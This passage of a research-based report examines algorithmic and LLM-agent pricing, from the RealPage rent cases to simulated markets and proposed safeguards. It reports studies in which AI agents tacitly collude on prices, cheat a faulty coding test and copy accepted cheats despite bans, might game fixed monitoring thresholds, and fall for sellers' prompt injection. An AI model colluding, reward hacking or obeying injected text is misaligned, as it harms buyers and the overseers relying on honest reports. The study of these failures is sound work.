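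Both estimates are indirect, because they depend on models of the rents that landlords would have charged if they had set them independently. Such models need assumptions about costs and about how readily tenants move. As in Germany, comparing buildings with and without the software will also understate its harm if those without it raise their rents because nearby competitors using it have raised theirs.

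### The settlement and its status

In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement with the Justice Department that regulates the software in some detail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains these main restrictions:

- **Recommendations.** When the software calculates a rent, it generally may not use private data from buildings with other owners. It may use public data, such as advertised rents. There is a narrow exception for buildings with too little history of their own, which may borrow data from a building in a different metropolitan area.
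- **Training.** RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. AIRM's three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and other models may not distinguish between areas at all.
- **Features.** The limits on daily changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must choose its own. Landlords must also set their own limits for automatic acceptance. RealPage may not discourage them from rejecting a recommendation or reward them for accepting one.
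- **People.** RealPage may not survey landlords for private data to use in recommending rents, or lead discussions of pricing strategy at its user meetings.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months. The settlement includes no admission of wrongdoing.

A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* thought the deal gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". RealPage saw it as a victory, according to WRE News' *RealPage Reaches Settlement with DOJ Over Rent Collusion Case*. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the government was still defending the deal in court against a group that favours stricter enforcement. The judge has since approved it, and in July a related filing by the U.S.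 Department of Justice (2026) described the judgment as entered.

That ended the federal case against RealPage, but not the states' cases. North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's claims were still active. RealPage argued that the federal deal made the states' claims moot, and a group of states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

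Renters had meanwhile brought their own class action against RealPage and about 50 landlords. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. Before legal fees, the total is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimated renters lost in 2023 alone.

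Because of these settlements, the attorneys general of Washington DC, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington state may seek fines and court orders but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

### The supplier and its customers as one unit

An assessor who examined only RealPage's models would learn how they turned data into a rent, but not how many competing buildings in Charlotte followed them. A profile of the kind Hsu and colleagues propose for financial agents could record the outside data used in one landlord's deployment and the employee who approved each rent, but not how that landlord's data affected the rents next door. Their separate profile for a shared platform might also miss the danger, which would come from which landlords shared RealPage's software, even if it worked exactly as designed.

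The appropriate unit is therefore the supplier together with its customers. This is larger than a deployment but smaller than the whole rental market, because it leaves out landlords who use other software or none. It is also practical to assess, since RealPage's customer records could show what share of apartments its software priced in each city, and its data feeds could show which landlords influenced each other. That share is a better guide to the hazard than any property of the code. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

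RealPage could also change what every customer received by changing one product, whereas a regulator going landlord by landlord would have to deal with thousands. But restricting only the supplier would let its customers recreate the arrangement elsewhere, so the government has pursued the landlords too. Courthouse News reports that the court approved a settlement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units.

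A proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, shows what rules for the users of pricing software need to cover. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge could not use a pricing product that relies on other landlords' private data, whoever sells it. Before switching to another supplier's product, it would have to notify the government and have the supplier certify that the product complies. Its own software could not pool data from the different owners whose buildings it manages, because those owners also compete with each other. It also could not agree with a rival manager to use a particular product.

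### What the law prohibits

The Sherman Act, the main US federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not a firm's independent decision to charge a high price. When a supplier helps competing customers coordinate, lawyers call the arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the supplier as the hub and the customers as the spokes. The hard part is usually proving that the customers agreed with each other. The Justice Department partly avoided this problem by relying on each landlord's agreement with RealPage to share data and use the software.

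This approach has limits. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The claim on appeal concerned the hotels' separate licences with the supplier, and the plaintiffs did not accuse the hotels of pooling confidential information through the software. The court held that buying the same product was not enough. A case against the German stations would be even harder to win because, as Clark and Ershov note, a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software would not violate competition law in most countries.

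Brunton (2026), in *Tackling Algorithmic Collusion Without Reinventing the Wheel*, argues that the rules against abuse of a dominant position suit such cases better than cartel law does. Brunton points out that one intermediary can influence a whole market even if the competitors neither communicate nor intend to coordinate. This approach makes sense for a supplier as large as RealPage, but it would not help if several small suppliers' programs learned to keep prices high together.

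New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, focuses on the tool and applies only to residential rents. It covers software that collects information such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, processes it with an algorithm and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents using such software can break the law without speaking to another landlord. The law makes no general exception for public data. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

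California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using one only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when somebody coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits over such conduct easier to bring, because plaintiffs' complaints no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

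The two kettle shops use the same agent, which reads the competing shop's prices, so it would probably count as a common pricing algorithm in California. But each shop chose the agent separately and nobody forces either to accept its prices, so the shops might well be acting legally. A law like New York's, extended to kettles, would be more likely to cover them.

| What the law targets | Example | What it can miss |
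|---|---|---|
| Agreement between firms | The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade | Rivals that adopt software independently |
| Common use of a tool | New York's rent law | Rivals whose different programs learn to respond to each other |
| Design of the tool | The RealPage judgment | High prices learned from permitted data, and suppliers the judgment does not bind |

The RealPage judgment is the clearest example of regulating design. Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* asks whether it could be a blueprint for safer pricing software. An engineer can check whether a model uses last month's leases or whether a limit on price changes is symmetrical, without proving anyone's intent.

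The judgment still lets RealPage use public prices, and margins at the German stations rose without private data. The same may not happen with rents, because petrol is a simpler product than an apartment and stations can change its price several times a day. But removing private data doesn't establish that rents will be competitive. To find out, someone would have to compare rents across cities after the change.

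Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could also test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. The German results suggest that such a test should run long enough for rival algorithms to learn from each other, which took about a year at the petrol stations.

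## Changing the rules while keeping the agents the same

The pricing software at German petrol stations seems to have taken about a year to learn to keep margins high. Large language models are already trained, so researchers can put several in a simulated market and get results after a few hundred rounds. They can then change one sentence of the agents' instructions, or one market rule, and run the same agents again to see the effect.

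### How language models set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used to study Q-learning. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent received its unit cost, up to 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

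Prices settled well above the competitive level of 1.47, but how far above depended on a few words in the agents' instructions. One version, the profit prompt, told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". Another, the undercutting prompt, said that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the profit gain (0% for competition, 100% for a perfect cartel) was about 55%. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, in some runs above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to a monopolist's.

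The remark about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether charging less than a competitor would typically sell more, the agents always said yes. Common sense is not a reliable guide to safe wording either. Another version of the undercutting prompt told agents to prefer profit now to profit later. The average price hardly changed, although this preference should in theory weaken collusion, as a low discount factor did with Q-learning. The agents' plans also became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

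To test whether these plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its other notes. Its price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup over cost. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. Deleting the notes cannot explain both results, so the content of the plans affects prices. But the effects are small, and fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

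A seller can't discover this behaviour by asking the model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it assured them it would not.

Fish and colleagues found the same problem in February 2026 when they repeated the experiment using the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%. This is further from a perfect cartel than GPT-4's result with the same prompt, but buyers would still pay far more than the competitive price.

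Real competitors may also use different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) simulated markets with four firms, using low-cost models from four AI companies with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over 20 runs for some of the combinations of models.

| Models running the four firms | Profit gain | Price |
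|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its firms priced too high, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many buyers bought nothing. The firms lost profit, and the remaining buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged. An assessor who measured only profits would have missed the high prices.

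It is less clear whether mixing models helps buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion weakens when different kinds of agent compete. In Lee's experiment, the average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in uniform ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some mixtures appeared to raise or lower collusion, but no effect remained significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. The differences between the uniform markets are much better established.

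The firm that leads prices upwards may not profit most. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and tended to settle at the highest price, but in mixed markets Claude and DeepSeek priced slightly below it and earned more. An authority that penalised only the price leader would let the firms that earned more keep their gains.

### A written ban and a system of fines

If wording has such unpredictable effects, a market's operator might do better to change what happens to agents that collude. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban with automatic monitoring and fines. Their firms engaged in Cournot competition, where each firm chooses how much to produce rather than what to charge, and the market price falls as total production rises.

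Two firms could each make products A and B. One firm's costs were $40 a unit for A and $50 for B, and the other's were the reverse. In the earlier study that this experiment was meant to replicate, a product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit the firms produce. With those figures, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for $63.33, and each firm would earn about $1,444 a round. If each firm made only its cheaper product, it would make 60 units, sell them for $70 each and earn $1,800. This is market division, a form of collusion in which rivals avoid competing on the same products.

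The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings, with 90 runs under each of three conditions:

- **Ungoverned.** The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and nothing restrained them.
- **Written ban.** The instructions also prohibited coordinating production, dividing the market and restricting output. They warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but there were no penalties.
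- **Governance graph.** A public, machine-readable rulebook set out the possible states of a firm (active, warned, fined, suspended or rehabilitated) and what could move it from one to another.

Under the governance graph, one program checked for four warning signs: firms changing production in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. Another program imposed the penalties. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm could earn back its good standing, and every round both firms received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

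The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised and dominated products than competing firms would.

| Condition | Average score | Strong or severe division | Severe division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 3.10 | 71% of runs | 50% of runs |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 69% of runs | 44% of runs |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24% of runs | 6% of runs |

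The governance graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall, but its effect varied widely between pairings. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the fines with a simple condition. Collusion does not pay if

p × S ≥ Δπ,

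where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its cost to the firm and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, Δπ is about $356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it deters market division if the firm expects a fine in at least 56% of rounds. With a 100% fine, 20% is enough.

The threat alone was not enough. The system issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so it seems to have worked largely by repeatedly correcting the firms.

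The main weakness is that the score measures dominance and specialisation, which are also two of the warning signs, and the notices told firms to diversify. The result shows that the agents responded to fines by changing the behaviour that the system measured, but not that buyers were better off. Suppose each firm makes 36 units of its cheaper product and 24 of the other. Buyers still pay $70, and each firm earns $1,560, more than under competition. But the run would score 0, because the firms specialise less than competing firms would. A better test would also measure prices. Profits fell by 16% compared with the ungoverned runs, but fines may account for some of that. The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

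Written bans can work, however. In the price-setting markets of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level, almost down to cost. This helps buyers in the short run, but a seller would have an obvious reason to delete the instruction. The two experiments differ in their models, markets and wording, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most. A firm that relies on a written ban should test it with the agents it will actually meet.

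### Varying one rule at a time

The governance graph changed several things at once, including the monitoring, the notices and the fines, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) proposes a stricter method. (Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail.) The tester keeps the agents, their goals and the task fixed, changes one rule, and attributes any change in behaviour to that rule.

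Chen tried this with a game in which three agents share 12 units of resources. Over three rounds, each decides how much to give towards a common target. If they reach the target, everyone still in the game survives. If they fall short, a rule decides who drops out, and if they are still short after the last round, everyone drops out. Chen combined every whole-number division of the 12 units with every target from 1 to 12, which gave 228 situations. Seven AI models played a total of 33,924 games under five different rules. All three agents in a game used the same model, so "population" here means three copies of one model.

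Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach it together in the first round, and everyone would survive. But if the rule removes the poorest agent after a failed round, they can give nothing at first, let that agent be removed, and contribute the 10 units later. The group still reaches its target, but it loses an agent unnecessarily.

The table shows the average share of agents that dropped out for three of the seven models.

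| What happens when the group falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody drops out until the last round, then everyone does | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| A random agent drops out | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| The agents vote on who drops out | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent drops out | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent drops out | 9% | 37% | 58% |

The gap between a model's best and worst rules ranged from 22 to 58 percentage points. No rule was safest for all seven models. Removing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe for four other models. Waiting until the last round was safest for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, which would have lost 41% of its agents if that rule had been the default. Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the best rule for any model in any of the 228 situations.

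Chen then tested whether naming the loser in the rule mattered. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent dropped out 81% of the time when the rule included a sentence stating that the poorest would lose. When Chen deleted that sentence but kept the consequences the same, the figure fell to 22%. Average contributions rose from 29% to 129% of the target.

Chen concludes that naming the loser causes the targeting. This is true in a sense, but deleting the name also removes information. An agent that does not know who will lose cannot plan around it, even if the payoffs are identical. When Chen kept the information and only made the language less dramatic, the poorest agent still dropped out in 84% of three-round games, compared with 87% under the original wording. So knowing who will lose probably matters more than how the rule describes it. Hiding the name also helped much less in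 three-round games, where the poorest agent still dropped out 65% of the time, because agents could often work out the rule after seeing who dropped out first.

### What carries over to markets

Chen's game is a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if someone contributes to a shared goal, but each player would rather someone else did. Unlike a market, it has no prices, buyers or new competitors, and the only loss is dropping out. The closest parallel in finance may be a clearing house, which guarantees trades between its members and needs a rule for who covers the losses when one of them defaults.

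More importantly, cooperation helps agents keep one another in the game in the volunteer's dilemma, but in a market it can let sellers overcharge their customers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost no agents under Chen's rule of waiting until the last round, but four copies of the same model captured 79% of the gain from a perfect cartel in Lee's market. These results show that a good score in Chen's game is no evidence that a model is safe to use for setting prices, though they do not prove that the same tendency caused both outcomes.

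The 22 to 58 points are therefore weak evidence of how much a trading rule could change prices or the risk of a crash. The method of changing one rule at a time is more useful. In the kettle market, a tester could run the same two agents with and without a ban on following a rival's price increase within a day, then repeat the comparison with other agents. To separate the effects of the governance graph's parts, a tester could send the same notices in every run but impose fines in only half the runs.

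Chen wants the results to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The operator first sets limits on how often the group may fail or sacrifice an agent unnecessarily. It then tests the proposed rules with its own agents in its own setting and approves only the rules that keep the group within those limits. Chen writes the set of approved rules as Φ(c, P), where c is the context and P is the population of agents. The safety case also lists the remaining risks, the evidence that would defeat its claims, and what the operator must monitor. The operator must test again if the resources, model, prompt or rule changes.

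One of Chen's measures could make a safety case look stronger than it is. It compares the share of AI agents that drop out with the share that drop out among simulated cooperative agents, which choose at random 10% of the time. Under the rule that waits until the last round, 47% of the simulated agents drop out. Gemini 3 Pro scores six points better than that, even though 41% of its agents dropped out. An operator should judge a rule by the actual share of agents that drop out.

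Limiting a safety case to one population is sensible, but it is harder to do in a market than for a company's own team of agents, because a seller usually does not know which models its rivals use or when they change them. In Lee's experiment, replacing two of the four Claude agents with DeepSeek lowered the profit gain from 79% to 33%, while replacing them with Gemini raised it to 92%. A seller could not keep its safety case up to date unless it learned of such changes. An exchange, a marketplace operator or a competition authority would be better able to keep one up to date if it could require firms to report them.

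### Cheating that spreads between agents

A list of models does not fully describe a population either, because agents also respond to what other agents have done. Chen's groups had three members, and the Cournot markets had two. Lee and colleagues, who study agent societies, argue that two or three agents negotiating prices are too few for effects such as cascading changes of opinion. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested teams and networks of up to 256 agents.

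Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass. In most experiments, the agents all ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, only 7% cheated.

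In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups used the same model and had the same ban on cheating.

The rules still affected how often agents cheated. Telling agents in a single sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they worked alone. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated. The effect of seeing one accepted cheat also varied by model. It raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

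In the networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours, apart from planting the one cheater. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

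Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. After honest agents warned about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated when the record gave no verdict on it, compared with 82% when the record had labelled it "accepted". Vaid therefore recommends that systems withhold the "accepted" label until code has passed hidden tests.

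These agents were teammates solving coding problems, whereas rival sellers do not usually show each other their methods. The closest parallel in a market is probably agents within one firm, or among the customers of one supplier, that share a log of strategies that worked. Suppose one trading agent breaks a rule, makes money and passes the automatic checks. Other agents that read the log might copy the violation, even though their instructions forbid it. An Agent Reliability Profile like the one Hsu and colleagues propose might not lapse, because the model, tools and controls would not have changed. To test for this, the firm could add a harmless example of an accepted violation to a copy of the log and see how many agents follow it.

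## Simulated marketplaces where agents buy from agents

In the pricing experiments, the sellers were software and the customers were a formula that turned prices into sales. In agent-to-agent commerce, the buyers are software agents too. A shopping agent must find sellers, question them, choose an offer and pay, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this kind of commerce.

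### From search to payment

Each customer and business in the simulation has its own LLM agent, and the agents interact only through a central platform. Both kinds of agent can send and collect messages. Only a customer's agent can search or pay, and only a business's agent can propose an order.

Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent writes a search query, and the platform returns the names and descriptions of some restaurants. The agent messages a few of them to ask about prices and music. The restaurants' agents reply with proposals that list items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent accepts one by paying for it, without a person approving the purchase.

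Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by the customer's utility,

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid and V is what a satisfactory purchase is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. The offers below are invented.

| Offer | Price | Live music | Customer's utility |
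|---|---|---|---|
| First to arrive | $12 | Yes | $10 |
| Second | $9 | Yes | $13 |
| Third | $7 | No | −$7 |

Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. The scoring is harsh, since most people would get some value from a good meal without a band, but it makes mistakes easy to count.

The larger of the two simulated markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Most of the commercial models did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items. That rule would choose the third offer above. When the platform gave each agent the three best-matching businesses instead of making it search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. So an agent's score depends heavily on the platform's search, even though the agent makes the purchase. All the models date from 2025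 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### More options and worse purchases

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results given to shopping agents from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell. In the restaurant market, it fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do.) Agents can compare more shops than a person has time for, but most contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its purchases.

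Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own design choices combined with the agents' limitations to produce this result. An agent with a long list contacts more unsuitable businesses. Those businesses' replies add to the text the model has to keep track of, and the first offers to arrive are more likely to be poor.

The model matters, because losses ranged from 4% to 65% on the same platform. A firm that deploys a shopping agent could add ordinary code that asks each business about the required amenities and discards any business that lacks them. But the most effective remedy is probably for the platform to let agents filter results by amenity and price, as many shopping websites do for people. That would help every customer, and the test with three well-chosen businesses suggests it would work. It would also give the platform more influence over which businesses make sales. *The Evolution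 of Digital Search* (2026), which draws on the same simulations, warns that small changes in how a platform ranks options can significantly alter the outcome.

### Paying the first seller to answer

The agents' most consistent behavior was to accept the first offer they received, which they did 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Choices were most balanced when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, and even then it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

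It is less clear how much this costs customers. In a related test of whether agents favour businesses near the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in the test of response times, taking the first offer was a sensible way to save effort. But if buyers behaved this way in the kettle market, a shop that charged €25 and answered in one second would outsell one that charged €20 and answered in three. The danger is that both shops would then have more reason to buy faster servers than to cut their prices.

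Bansal and colleagues think the habit may reflect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions over time. But sellers gain from speed only because the platform delivers offers one by one. The platform could instead hold all the offers for a minute and deliver them together in random order. A customer's own software could do much the same by not paying until several offers had arrived or a deadline had passed.

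Either change would help only if the model then compared the offers. Kireyev (2026) tested this in *PriceBench* with 28 models and 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five of the models, all small or weak, picked the first hotel listed in 88–100% of cases, regardless of the hotels' features. Random ordering would stop sellers from exploiting these models, but their users would get a random hotel, and only a better model would fix that. The other 23 models responded to the hotels' features.

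Those 23 still chose very differently. On the same set of choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the models' choices implied that, for a $250 room, one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A travel company that switched to the smallest model to save money would change what its customers bought. The difference is a property of the model, but the company could probably remove much of it by asking customers how they weigh price against quality and telling the model.

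### Sellers that try to manipulate the buyer

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses write dishonest descriptions of themselves. Some claimed false credentials or popularity, some spread fear about their competitors, and some included text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent, a technique called prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulative business after a prompt injection. The small models also paid more to businesses with false credentials. Since all the models used the same platform, resistance to prompt injection is largely a property of the model, and a laboratory can test for it one model at a time.

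False claims are different, because even a careful reader can't tell from a restaurant's description whether its award is real. The platform didn't check what businesses said about themselves. It could verify credentials before displaying them, which would protect customers whether their agents run on weak or strong models.

### People represented by weaker models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran in December 2025, where agents traded employees' real belongings rather than imaginary goods. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each volunteer's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting the volunteers. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers met to exchange the goods.

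Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. No participant knew about the difference until after the closing survey.

People with Haiku completed about two fewer deals on average than people with Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

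The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in another, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

The evidence is limited because the volunteers worked for Anthropic, which makes both models, and nobody exchanged goods on the terms that Haiku negotiated. Anthropic also says the price gaps may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. But Anthropic assigned the models at random, so this is better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own agents.

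A test of Haiku alone would have shown that it makes deals its owner considers fair. Haiku's disadvantage appears only when somebody runs the same market with different models, which an ordinary user cannot do. A user could avoid this disadvantage by paying for the stronger model, but on price this mostly moves the loss to the other side. Anthropic estimates that if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would change by only 23 cents. A platform could instead give everyone the same model or show what similar items had sold for.

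### Sandbox economies

If so many of these problems depend on the platform, it makes sense to design the market itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind propose this in two papers. The first, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another.

Tomašev and colleagues classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is intentional if somebody designed it for a purpose, and spontaneous if it grew out of many separate decisions to adopt agents. Permeability is how much events inside the economy affect the outside world, and vice versa. Microsoft's simulation was intentional and sealed off. Project Deal was intentional and slightly permeable, since one of its four runs ended with people exchanging goods. Tomašev and colleagues expect the world to drift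 towards a spontaneous and highly permeable economy, in which a crash among agents could spread to everyone else.

They acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents are worth having only if they can get things done outside it. The aim is therefore to control the economy's connections to the outside. For example, agents could trade in a separate currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money.

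Tomašev and colleagues also want to prevent people with better agents from taking the best of everything. They suggest giving every user the same amount of this currency and auctioning shared resources, such as computing power, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result would be fair if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Project Deal gives some reason to doubt that equal budgets are enough, because everyone started with $100 and people with weaker agents still got worse prices. Its agents haggled rather than bidding in an auction, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may also bid better.

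### Four layers of safeguards

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of specialised agents that hire one another. Testing each agent separately could miss it, because no single agent would be able to do all those tasks. They propose four layers of safeguards, which also apply to markets of less capable agents.

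| Layer | Examples of safeguards | What an assessor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled connections to the outside, identities tied to legal owners, deposits that agents lose for misconduct, circuit breakers | The platform and its rules |
| Baseline agent safety | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, containment | Each agent, before entry and regularly afterwards |
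| Monitoring and oversight | Live indicators of risk, trained human overseers, deliberate attempts to break the system | All the agents together, as they trade |
| Regulation | Liability rules, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Owners, operators and insurers |

The circuit breakers would act in steps. If trading between agents suddenly sped up, the platform might first raise fees or limit how often the busiest agents could act, and pause the whole market only if that failed. Shutting down one agent would also require stopping any tasks it had delegated to others. Monitors would keep their exact thresholds secret and change them, since agents could learn to stay just below a fixed limit.

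The kettle agents show why one layer is not enough. Each would probably pass the entry tests, and prices that rise by a euro at a time would not trigger a circuit breaker designed for sudden surges. Monitoring might catch them, because Tomašev and colleagues want it to look for price-fixing patterns, including tacit collusion. They accept that the layers are robust together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. That would be hard to ensure if the AI overseers ran on the same models as the traders.

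Many of these measures do not exist yet, but Aiersilan and Savitt simulated several of them in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They measured "toxicity", the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful, and welfare, which reflects the agents' payoffs. In their main result, strict rules reduced welfare by 40.2% and left toxicity unchanged at 0.300.

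That comparison is misleading because the two markets had different mixes of agents and different payoffs. Four of the seven agents in the strict market were opportunistic, deceptive or adversarial, compared with two of the five in the market without rules, so equal toxicity could mean that the rules worked.

Aiersilan and Savitt's tests that changed one setting and kept the agents the same are more useful. Raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly. But most of the agents followed fixed scripts, so they could not have learned to behave better in response to the tax. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' Cournot markets, fines did change how LLM agents behaved.

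The results for circuit breakers depended on the threshold. These breakers froze any agent whose record became too toxic.

| Toxicity at which the breaker freezes an agent | Toxicity of the market | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
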